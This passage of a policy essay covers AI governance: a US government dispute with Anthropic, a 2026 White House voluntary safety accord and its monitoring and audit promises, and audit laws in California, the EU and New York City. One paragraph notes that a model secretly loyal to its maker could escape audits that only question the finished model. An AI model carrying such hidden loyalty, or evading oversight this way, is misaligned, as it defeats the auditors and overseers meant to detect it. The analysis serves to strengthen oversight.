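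Anthropic still had some protection. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it, although an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. According to Dispatches, Claude was also so deeply embedded in government systems that officials would struggle to remove it. That dependence would have strengthened the company's position, but it should worry anyone who fears private power as much as state power.

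Hall writes that powerful models can become tools of repression if they lack good values, but that a company has no mandate to overrule an elected government. He thinks the answer lies in rules made outside the companies. In this case the government asked for more freedom to use AI against its own population, and the most visible resistance came from a private firm. The case points towards power concentrating in the state if the government can punish such resistance, and in the industry if it can't.

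### The White House accord

Seven months later, on 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies, including Anthropic (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

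The White House presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm contrasts this approach with a June order that set up voluntary government checks on leading models before their release.

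The promises concern hacking and biological and chemical weapons more than the abuse of power. As Crowell & Moring and others describe them, none of the four layers specifically covers a model that is secretly loyal to its maker. An auditor might still look for such a model, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. If the companies chose audits that only put questions to the finished model, Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that a hidden loyalty could easily go unnoticed.

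On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by the beginning of February 2027. In November Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised what the article's headline called a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may do them. Her question is still a good one, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems.

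The accord preserves the position of the companies that signed it and gives no new power to courts, legislators or the public. If the companies keep their promises, more people inside and outside each company will be able to notice wrongdoing, which is a modest step away from concentrated power. But the accord would not stop a president and a company head who were working together to concentrate power.

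### Laws on outside audits

A law can require an audit even when neither the company nor the president wants one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits of the most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require an outside audit, and as Dispatches explains, developers may write their own standards and change them. In early 2026 the campaign group PauseAI US accused OpenAI of releasing a model that did not meet the company's own standards and asked the state's attorney general to investigate.

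The European Union goes further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

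New York City's experience suggests that an audit law can produce few audits. Since July 2023, employers who use automated tools to choose between job applicants have had to publish an independent audit for bias. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them, so outsiders could not tell which ones were breaking it.
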